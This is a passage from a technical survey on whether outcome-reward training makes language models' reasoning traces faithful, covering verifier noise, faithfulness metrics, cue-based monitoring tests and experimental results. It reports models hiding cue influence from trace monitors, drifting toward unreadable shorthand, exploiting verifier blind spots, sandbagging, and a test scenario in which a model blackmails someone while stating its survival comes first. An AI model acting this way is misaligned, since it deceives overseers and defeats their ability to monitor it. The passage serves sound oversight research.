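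### How much verifier error training can tolerate

A model that marks proofs will make mistakes, and so will an incomplete set of tests. Rad and colleagues worked out what such mistakes do to GRPO. Their false positives are wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Write TPR for the share of correct outputs it accepts (the true-positive rate) and FPR for the share of wrong outputs it accepts (the false-positive rate). Correct outputs then earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so the direction of learning depends on the difference:

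J = TPR − FPR

If w is the probability of a wrong output and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, the average change is

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

When J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer. When J is zero, their share does not change on average, and when J is negative, it grows until wrong outputs dominate. With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and the formula reduces to the one given earlier for the success rate.

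Wen and colleagues' theorem uses the same algebra. Checking the final answer acts as a noisy test of the reasoning, accepting sound traces at rate α and flawed ones at rate β. In the 34% example, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, so the test's J, which is α − β, is 0.7.

Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, randomly reversing some of the verifier's decisions. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the averages of five runs.

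| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. The theory also implies that when J is positive, noise slows learning but every run eventually reaches the same accuracy. The experiment cannot confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind.

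Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones when J was 0.3 in both cases. The formula explains this difference early in training. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 when the verifier rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones, so learning starts more than twice as fast in the first case. Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with their formula for the end of training, but that formula predicts faster convergence when the verifier rejects no correct programs, and that condition did worse.

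The experiment also reversed each decision independently, whereas real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a set of tests accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, but includes no empty list. Its J is 0.7, well above zero, yet it accepts every program whose only fault is to crash on empty lists. Training can reinforce that fault in the same way as the flawed shortcut above. A positive J is therefore reassuring when the verifier's errors are random, but much less so when the model can learn to produce the errors that the verifier misses.

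### A sound trace may not be a faithful one

A trace is sound if its steps are correct and support the conclusion, whether or not it is faithful to how the model reached the answer. Some papers use the words differently. Gui and colleagues, for instance, call a step faithful if the supplied documents support it, which is closer to soundness as defined here.

A trace can be sound but unfaithful. For example, a model might remember from its training data that x is 5 in the equations x + y = 10 and 2x − y = 5, then write out a correct derivation that it didn't use to get the answer. A trace can also be faithful but unsound, since a model might rely on an invalid rule that happens to work for these numbers and write that rule down.

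Some false positives suggest that the trace was unfaithful. The tetrahedron solution contains no calculation that could have produced 104. In one of Uesato and colleagues' examples, a model writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly doubles the daily number of face masks, so it probably did not rely on the sentence as written. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

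A valid derivation does not show that the model used it to reach the answer. If a model remembers the answer and then writes a valid derivation, even a perfect proof verifier would accept the derivation, because the text could be identical to one that the model had actually used.

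## How can one tell whether the trace reflects how the answer was reached?

To tell whether the model used a trace, an experimenter has to change the trace or the prompt and see what happens to the answer, because reading the trace cannot settle the question. Even before an experiment, one can work out from the gradient when an outcome reward gives any reason to expect a faithful trace.

### What the reward does to the trace

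The trace term of the policy gradient weights each trace by q(z) − p, so it averages to zero when every trace leaves the model equally likely to be right. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time whatever it writes first, a careful derivation and a line of filler both earn an average reward of 0.95. In that case, the reward doesn't push the model to keep the trace informative or to drop it.

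The traces can still change. Individual updates are noisy, and KL penalties and length rules can favour some traces over others. The same parameters also produce both the trace and the answer, so learning to answer better can alter the traces as a side effect.

Rollouts can also look alike because the reward keeps the model writing full working. Suppose the model writes full working 99% of the time and is then right 95% of the time, but is right only 50% of the time after a vague trace. Vague traces are rare, but the weight on them averages about −0.45, so training makes them less likely.

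If a task cannot be done without written steps, as with Ran-Milo and colleagues' long chains, the reward shapes the trace, but only towards text that helps the model answer correctly. Suppose the model uses clear working half the time and is then right 90% of the time, and otherwise uses a private shorthand and is right 94% of the time. The average reward is 0.92, so clear working gets an average weight of −0.02 and the shorthand gets +0.02. Training therefore favours the shorthand, even if nobody else can follow it. A model that learned from human writing probably works best with ordinary steps at first, but the reward does not favour keeping them just because readers can follow them.

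*The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that a model can receive full reward with a justification that played no part in reaching the answer. But a justification that reflects how the model reached the answer would receive the same reward, so the argument shows only that the reward permits unfaithful justifications, not that training leads to them.

A finer-grained reward can also fail to distinguish traces that reflect how the answer was reached from those that don't. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a trace according to the probability that the model then gives each token of the reference answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the reward is 0.65 with an arithmetic mean and 0.60 with a geometric mean. Traces that lead to the same token probabilities earn the same reward.

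### Four properties that can come apart

Researchers use "faithful" for at least four properties. Causal dependence means the answer would change if the trace changed in a relevant way. Sufficiency means an outside reader could work out the answer from the trace. Consistency means the model's final answer matches the conclusion of its trace. Disclosure means the trace mentions what influenced the answer.

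If a model has memorized that x is 5 and then writes a valid derivation, its trace is sufficient and consistent, but its answer does not depend on the trace. When a model works in a private shorthand instead, its answer does depend on the trace, but the trace is not sufficient for anyone else to reach that answer.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make a similar division and argue that faithfulness requires three logically independent properties. Writing P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they define sufficiency as a low entropy H(A | C), meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the trace is known. Necessity is causal dependence. Completeness requires

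I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

which means that, given the trace, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer.

Completeness is close to disclosure but weaker. Suppose a remark in the prompt favours a wrong answer, and the model reaches that answer through a series of small misjudgements. All of the remark's influence on the answer may then pass through the trace, even though the trace never mentions the remark.

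Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found influence of this kind in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which such a remark made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to pick the favoured wrong option. For each question, they took a trace that led to that option and never mentioned the remark. They copied the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the remark, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The model picked the wrong option more often as they copied more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The answers therefore depended on the traces, even though the traces did not disclose the remark's influence. The model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained the remark, which suggests that the remark made it less likely to reconsider.

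### Cutting the trace short

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes along the trace. The software cuts a trace of T tokens after each token k and makes the model answer at once. Write p(k) for the probability it then gives to the answer it gave after the full trace, and p(T) for the probability with the trace complete. The score is

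CIR = (1/T) Σ JS( p(k), p(T) )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, which here have only two outcomes, this answer or any other. For probabilities a and b,

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − ½ H(a) − ½ H(b)

where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). For 0.1 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each of the two probabilities has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The divergence is therefore 0.53 bits. The table applies this to four invented traces that all end with a probability of 0.9.

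| Probability of the final answer | CIR |
|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 0 |
| 0.1 for the first half, then 0.9 | 0.27 bits |
| 0.1 for the first 90%, then 0.9 | 0.48 bits |
| 0.1 for the first quarter, then 0.9 | 0.13 bits |

With natural logarithms, the 0.27 would be 0.18, so scores are comparable only if they use the same base.

The last row could describe a model that solves the problem in 500 tokens and uses another 1,500 to check its answer. If it had stopped after 1,000 tokens, its CIR would have been 0.27. So CIR falls when the model checks its work and finds no mistake, even though the check could have changed the answer.

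The first row also has several possible explanations. The model may have done an easy sum before writing anything and then written out the same sum for the user. In that case, its answer didn't need the trace, but the trace may still describe the calculation correctly. The test only shortens a trace that the model has already written, so a CIR of zero isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that the answer is independent of the trace, given the question. A trace supporting a different answer might still have led the model to change its answer.

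Cutting a trace short is also a poor way to tell which steps mattered. Suppose the first sentence chooses the right method and the last one does the decisive calculation. The model can't answer correctly until the trace includes the calculation, so the choice of method appears to contribute nothing. *Thought Anchors* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of making a model answer early. Probes for the reference answer have a similar problem with preparatory steps.

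Truncation can also overstate how much a model's answer depends on the trace, because the model may behave differently when its reasoning stops abruptly. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak at a given point in a group conversation. Without any reasoning, the model chose to speak at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent. Cutting its traces short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real trace moved decisions back towards those the model made with the whole trace, so the content had a modest influence. Without a filler control, a truncation test can't separate the effect of losing the content from the effect of disturbing the format.

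### Asking another model to follow the trace

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* also defines Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). The software deletes every exact match of the model's answer from the trace, then gives the trace to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. It tells the second model to follow the steps without using outside knowledge. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. A vague trace should score 0, because from a vague trace the second model can answer only when it sees the question.

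The formula compares the two replies with each other, not with the original model's answer. Taken literally, it would count two replies of "no answer found" as a match, so an implementation has to exclude that case. Exact deletion can also remove too much or too little. In the algebra problem, removing every 5 would damage the equation 2x − y = 5 but leave "five" and "10/2" in place.

The paper calls SR permissive because a trace can score 1 with steps missing. A trace can also score well by repeating the question, which would give the second model the same information both times, so a stricter version, SR−, also removes paraphrases of the question. SR scores from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.97, but both are small OpenAI models, and a person or a much stronger model might need more or fewer steps.

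Jia, Benton and Easley instead measure how uncertain a second model is about the answer after reading the trace. This gives a graded score, but uncertainty will also be low if the second model confidently misreads the trace. Both measures describe what a reader can get from the text, but neither shows whether the original model used it.

### Putting a mistake into the trace

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) test causal dependence and consistency together on 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible reasoning with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer. The model under test continues a trace that begins with this text. A language model then identifies the stance that each part of the output takes.

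An output is stance-consistent if each part takes the same position as the parts before it or explicitly explains what was wrong with them. The inserted reasoning has causal influence if it changes the position of the model's own reasoning or of its answer. If o is the normal output, o′ is the output after the insertion, χ marks stance consistency and κ marks causal influence, then the score is

RF = 1 if χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1, and 0 otherwise

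The test includes only problems where the inserted reasoning argues for a different answer from the model's own. If both argued for 5, an unchanged answer would not show whether the model had used the inserted reasoning. Two models may therefore be tested on different sets of problems, so Han and colleagues also report how many problems each model's score covers.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar insertion but scores it differently. In multiple-choice questions, a false restatement of the options is inserted partway through the trace. The model passes if it points out the mistake and keeps its original conclusion, or if it follows the mistake and changes its conclusion to match. The table applies both rules to the algebra problem, where the model normally concludes that x is 5 and the inserted text contains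 a sign error that leads to 15.

| What the model does after the slip | RFEval | Xiong, Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it, concludes 15 and answers 15 | Pass | Pass |
| Points it out, concludes 5 and answers 5 | Fail | Pass |
| Says nothing about it, concludes 5 and answers 5 | Fail | Fail |
| Follows it and concludes 15, but answers 5 without explanation | Fail | Pass |

The second row shows a serious problem with RFEval as a measure of faithfulness. Under its formula, a model that openly corrects the slip shows no causal influence, because neither the conclusion of its reasoning nor its answer changes. A model that catches mistakes well can therefore score badly even if its trace accurately records how it reached the answer. In the fourth row, the insertion rule from Xiong, Qi and colleagues applies only to the trace's conclusion, so they use separate draft-to-answer tests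 for the step from that conclusion to the answer.

These tests edit only the conclusion of a finished trace, for example by changing "so x = 5" to "so x = 15". Draft-Answer Consistency is 1 if the model then answers 15. Draft Reliance is 1 if the model gives the same answer whether it must answer immediately or may write an explanation first.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues interpret a reliance score of 1 as meaning that the trace alone determines the answer, but a model that ignores the trace and remembers the answer would give 5 both times and also score 1. Telling these cases apart requires the consistency score. Failing the consistency test can be sensible, because every line before the edited conclusion still supports 5, and a model that follows those lines instead of the conclusion is still using the trace. The researchers acknowledge that such failures may sometimes improve accuracy, but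 they want the answer to match the stated conclusion so that people can monitor and control the model through its trace.

### Letting the model write the alternative

All these edits insert text that the model might never have written at that point in the trace. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in an invented scenario where a model can blackmail someone with private information. They inserted sentences into the trace that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes stopped the blackmail altogether. A test that inserts text from elsewhere can therefore make a trace look less important than it is.

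The alternative is to resample. The software returns to the point just before a sentence, lets the model write a different one and continue to an answer, and repeats this many times. The sentence's counterfactual importance, as *Thought Anchors* defines it, is

D( answers when the new sentence has a different meaning ‖ answers after the original sentence )

where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. Because the model continues the trace after the change, an early choice of method can get credit for the calculations that follow from it.

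A removed idea may come back a few sentences later, which would make it look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea is absent from the rest of the trace, and count how many attempts this takes. With this method, they found that sentences in which the model declared that its own survival came first had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed anyone, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalizations. The method takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, as in their experiments, a trace of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations before any repeated removals.

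Resampling also works poorly for capable models on easy tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of working out whether a logical expression is true or false. A strong model reaches the right answer from any point in its trace, because it can redo whatever step is missing. Every step then seems unnecessary, although the model may have used each one the first time. Resampling is more informative on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

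### Planting a cue in the prompt

Cue tests measure disclosure. The experimenter gives the model each question twice, once as normal and once with a cue that points to a wrong answer. A second model, the monitor, reads the output and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. In the simplest form, the score is

sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has zero specificity and scores 0. One that flags half the answers at random scores 0.25, which is a more useful baseline than zero.

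The experimenter cannot directly observe which answers the cue influenced, because the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer without it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, correct for this. Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 50% of the time with the cue and 10% without it. The cue then accounts for 40 of every 50 suggested answers given with it, or 80%. If the monitor flags 60% of those 50, the corrected sensitivity is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. For specificity, they measure the share of outputs the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, first when there was no cue and then when the model saw the cue but did not follow it, and take the geometric mean of the two. If these shares are 98% and 90%, the specificity is 0.94. The final score is the product of sensitivity and specificity, 0.70.

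This correction assumes that the monitor flags only answers that the cue changed. If some of the flagged answers would have been the same without the cue, the sensitivity is too high. The score also leaves out questions on which the cue had no positive effect. As a model learns to resist cues, its score is based on fewer and possibly less typical questions.

The choice of monitor also affects the scores. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju compared scores from two monitors on five tests and found correlations between 0.88 and 0.98 on four of them, but only 0.62 on the programming test.

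A high score shows only that the monitor can detect this kind of cue. The trace might still omit a memorized answer or an influence that nobody thought to plant, and the rest of the trace might not have contributed to the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model mentions the cue because it attends closely to the prompt, even though its answer depends little on its reasoning. The reverse error is also possible. In the traces that Macar and colleagues copied, the answer depended on the reasoning, but a monitor looking for a mention of the remark would have found none.

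### Looking inside the model

A researcher with access to the model's internals can hide text from the answer tokens without rewriting it. Jia, Benton and Easley block the answer tokens from attending to the trace and measure the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without the block. A large divergence should mean that the trace was necessary. They also block attention to the prompt, and a large divergence then should mean that information reached the answer directly from the prompt.

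Blocking the prompt in this way stops only its direct influence on the answer. The model processed the trace with the prompt in its context, so its internal representations of the trace tokens can still carry information about the prompt that the text lacks. A trace could therefore pass this test for completeness even if a human reader would find it incomplete.

These divergences are also hard to interpret when the model is nearly certain of its answer. In Mendi and Bent's task, the probability of the chosen action was close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so a measure based on changes in that probability was almost zero in every case, including controls where the reasoning was known to come after the decision.

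Jia, Benton and Easley prefer a measure based on gradients. They calculate how sensitive the answer's log-probability is to a small change in each token's numerical representation, then take the trace tokens' share of the total sensitivity. A longer trace may get a larger share simply because it has more tokens to add up.

To validate its measures, the paper compares two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the divergence for hiding the trace ranked the DeepSeek model higher. The paper concludes that this divergence is unreliable. That may be right, but the judges assessed whether a model disclosed the hint, whereas the divergence is meant to measure how much the answer depends on the trace.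 If these properties are independent, a model can disclose hints more often and still depend less on its trace. With only two models, a measure also has a 50% chance of producing the expected order by luck.

Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the decision from the model's internal activations. Mendi and Bent scored their probes by how often the probe ranked a random case where the model spoke above one where it stayed silent, so guessing would give 0.5. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier given only the input text. At the end of the trace, it scored 0.98. This is consistent with the decision forming during the reasoning, but the late probe may instead be detecting a conclusion already stated in the trace, because the activations also contain information about the text the model has just written.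 Even a successful early probe shows only that the activations contained information about the answer, not that the model used it.

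## Does answer-only training make traces more or less faithful?

Answer-only training has made traces more faithful in some experiments and less faithful in others. The most direct test is to measure how faithful a model's traces are before and after training it with an outcome reward.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can score. The tasks include geometry, letter games, small sudokus and matrix operations. The researchers chose tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded, so that it had something to learn from. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight rollouts per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

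CIR, which measures how much the probability of the answer changes along the trace, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. SR, which measures whether a second model gets the same answer from the trace with and without the question, fell on 17. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, each measure would fall on about 20 tasks, so these counts show no consistent direction.

Some individual traces changed a lot, though. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations and calculate where the lines met, and both measures rose. On a task that involves rotating and cropping matrices, the model's accuracy improved while its trace shrank to a vague plan. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle. The prompt showed the required format with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and by the end of training the model wrote only those words as its trace.

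Initial trace scores partly predicted final ones, with a rank correlation across tasks of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. A model that began with vague traces therefore tended to end with them, even though the reward did not favour them.

### Training the same model without a trace

The study also has a control that most others lack, a second set of models trained with the same procedure but with a prompt that made them answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly did better by 5.3 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the models that wrote a trace did better by 18 points.

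So in the first group, the model could learn the task without a trace. This fits the policy gradient, which can raise accuracy through the answer term alone when the choice of trace makes no difference. When a model's answer hardly changes along the trace and another model learns as much without one, the simplest explanation is that the first model didn't use its trace. The control doesn't prove this, because a model can use a trace it doesn't need.

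Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. But both measures also rose on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A model of this size probably needs written working to solve competition problems, so rewarding correct answers would have favoured traces that contained it.

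The link between accuracy and the two measures also varied with model size. With the 3-billion-parameter model, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in SR (a correlation of 0.57) but not clearly with gains in CIR (0.17). Both correlations were significant with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and neither was with the 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, whereas the largest model's SR generally improved. Whether a task requires a trace therefore seems to explain gains in SR and CIR better than the size of the accuracy gain does. Large accuracy gains may just be more common when the trace is necessary.

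### Disclosure rises early, then stalls

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju studied disclosure instead. They started from two models that had already learned to write long traces, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained each with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and format, and tested checkpoints during training. In most tests, they planted a cue in the prompt and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the monitor. The score is the monitor's sensitivity times its specificity.

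The table shows how much the score rose above the starting model's in the first 300 steps, and how much more it rose after that. The figures are averages over the two models on science, programming and some general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
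| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

If specificity stays at 0.9, a gain of 0.15 means the monitor catches about 17 more of every 100 influenced answers. That is a useful improvement, given that the reward doesn't depend on disclosure. But the early column uses the best checkpoint, so chance errors inflate the gain. If a run has six early checkpoints, training changes nothing, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best checkpoint will still appear to gain about 0.06 on average, as much as the science data produced.

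The improvement also depended on where the test questions came from. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly worse at disclosing cues on science questions and much worse on programming questions. It also did much worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability).

Instruction-following data, in which the model must satisfy explicit constraints, seemed to help most, especially when combined with other data. The table below compares the best overall scores. In the last column, the model trained for 600 steps on the other three types of data and then for another 600 on instruction-following data.

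| Starting model | Instruction following only | All except instruction following | All four types | Instruction following added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.603 | 0.542 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
| Distilled 1.5B | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.566 |

Adding the data afterwards gave the best score for both models, but those runs were also 50% longer than the others. The smaller model did worse with instruction-following data alone than with the other three types together, and its performance on ordinary tasks declined substantially. So these data are not a reliable fix on their own.

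Skill at following instructions did not explain the gains either. Among models that had not trained on such data, those that followed instructions better were not clearly better at disclosing cues. General ability also did not reliably predict disclosure. The correlation between accuracy and disclosure was positive in some domains and negative in others, and the signs differed between the two models.

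### Harder problems and longer limits

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju then varied the difficulty of the mathematics problems used to train the smaller model. They classed a problem as easy if the model solved it in at least half of 16 attempts, and as hard if the model solved it at least once but in no more than half. After 400 steps, the average score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a mixture and 0.21 with hard ones. On mathematics questions, the model scored 0.45 when trained on easy problems and 0.06 when trained on hard ones.

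This may not conflict with the rise in CIR and SR on the hardest level of MATH, because "hard" means different things in the two experiments. In the MATH experiment, the model's accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, so it learned to solve many of the problems. In Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju's experiment, the model had few successes to learn from on the hard problems, and its accuracy ended up much lower than with easier problems. The two experiments also measured different properties, and a model could come to rely more on its working without becoming more likely to mention a cue.

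Raising the limit on response length during training had a similar effect. The average score fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although accuracy was slightly better with the longer limits. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju suggest that longer limits encourage diffuse, repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor.

In the ReasoningGym experiments, by contrast, tasks with longer traces had higher CIR and SR, with length correlations of 0.70 and 0.59 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But many of those traces were very short, and a trace of a few words gives a second model almost nothing to follow. Expanding ten words into a page of working can make a trace far more informative, but going from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 may only make the important sentence harder to find.

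Both of Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju's models also disclosed cues less reliably on harder questions. The researchers suspect that when a model can't work out the answer, it uses the cue without saying so. If so, models disclose cues least reliably when they have the most reason to rely on them.

### Does more disclosure mean more use of the trace?

Checkpoints with higher disclosure scores usually had lower entropy, meaning the model was more certain of its next tokens. On medical questions, the correlation for the smaller model was about −0.82. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju propose that training narrows the model's output to a few reasoning patterns that are easier to monitor.

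Lower entropy may be part of the reason disclosure rose, but checkpoints from the same run are weak evidence for this. Entropy tends to fall during training and disclosure tended to rise early on, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A stronger test would be to lower entropy by other means and check whether disclosure improves.

Their measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, are more surprising. In checkpoints with better disclosure, the answer tokens tended to attend less to the trace, while both the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt. If training had made the answer depend more on the reasoning, one might expect the answer tokens to attend more to the trace. They therefore warn that a model may mention the cue without relying more on its reasoning.

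Attention weights alone don't show how much a model uses a piece of text, so the researchers also changed the conclusion of finished traces and checked whether the answer followed. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with the cue tests, in that checkpoints that disclosed cues better also did better on this test. For the smaller model, the agreement held on mathematics but varied on general questions. The gain for Qwen3-4B was therefore probably more than a habit of repeating the prompt.

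### A lower score when reinforcement learning follows imitation

Results are less favourable on RFEval, the benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning at the start of a trace. Han and colleagues tested 12 open models and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. The share judged faithful ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, it was lowest for programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%).

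In most failures, the model changed its position after the insertion without explaining why. The gpt-oss models often did this immediately, restarting as though the flawed argument were not there. Qwen models and those distilled from R1 more often departed from their own reasoning later, in the explanation or the answer. The overall failure rate does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the 12 models also differ in size, data and earlier training.

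Comparisons within a model family are more informative. The table gives the share of outputs that passed for released versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. Coverage is the share of problems on which the inserted reasoning contradicted the model's own position.

| Version | MiMo-7B, passed | MiMo-7B, coverage | Olmo-3-7B, passed | Olmo-3-7B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 69% | 65.9% | 42% |
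| SFT only | 60.1% | 74% | 61.4% | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | 54% | not tested | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 72% | 50.9% | 73% |

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the pass rate by 13.7 points in one model family and 10.5 in the other, at similar coverage. Han and colleagues point out that SFT rewards every token of a coherent trace, while reinforcement learning mainly scores the answer and the format. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning without SFT left MiMo's score almost unchanged. That version had lower coverage, so the comparison is less exact, but if outcome rewards were harmful in general, the harm should have appeared there too.

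The MiMo version trained with SFT before reinforcement learning passed the test on only 7.1% of mathematics problems, compared with 33.5% for the version without SFT. On legal questions, it passed 85.8% of the time, compared with 77.9%. A capable model can spot a wrong inserted argument most easily in mathematics, so the low score there may partly reflect a better ability to reject bad reasoning.

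Suppose a model follows the flawed argument on 60 of 100 problems before reinforcement learning and on 46 afterwards, because it now solves 14 more correctly. If a trace counts as faithful only when it follows the flawed argument, the model's faithfulness score drops from 60% to 46%, whether the model openly corrects the argument on those 14 problems or silently ignores it.

Open corrections are unlikely to explain the whole decline, since unexplained changes of position caused most failures across the 12 models. A silent correction is a problem for someone reading the trace, who sees an argument for one answer followed by a different answer. But o3 wrote that argument, not the model being tested. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of text a model tends to produce, so after training, o3's argument may be less similar to the model's own text and influence it less.

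Han and colleagues also scored outputs from four models distilled from R1, using a publicly available reward for writing reasoning in clear steps. Inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones, 0.67 compared with 0.63, but they scored higher for only two of the models and lower for the other two. This reward scores the form of the trace, so the result is not evidence about rewarding the answer alone.

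### Comparing models that are already trained

The most favourable results come from comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They counted only cases where the cue changed the model's answer, and used a judge model to check whether the trace acknowledged this influence, which required more than repeating the cue. The table shows how often the reasoning models acknowledged four of the cues, next to the best result from any model without reasoning training.

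| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested option | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for the option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. When the user simply objected to an answer and asked whether the model was sure, all the models acknowledged that influence close to 0% of the time. The reasoning models therefore do have an advantage on these tests, but it depends heavily on the cue. They also wrote traces two to five times as long, which gave them more opportunities to mention a cue, but the advantage remained when the researchers penalized false acknowledgements.

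One possible reason is that ordinary models learn to hide such influences. Developers often train them with a reward model that scores the whole output, and a reader may dislike an answer that openly defers to a professor. To test this, Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a substitute reward model to rate pairs of outputs that gave the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue. Excluding ties, it scored the output without the acknowledgement higher in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the pair. An outcome reward would give both outputs the same score. On this account, answer-only training avoids discouraging disclosure but doesn't teach it.

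The comparison between R1 and V3 can't establish this, because their training differed in many other ways. R1 also learned from human-edited traces before its later reinforcement learning, and imitation alone can pass on the habit. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, while the original instruction-tuned model almost never did. Testing R1-Zero, which skipped the stage with edited traces, would show more clearly where R1 acquired the habit.

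In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) reached an even stronger conclusion from tests of 16 models. They asked each model to reason step by step, then deleted one sentence of its reply at a time and asked for an answer based on the question and the remaining sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. The table shows some of the results for two tasks, classifying reviews as positive or negative and solving the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

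| Model | Necessity, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
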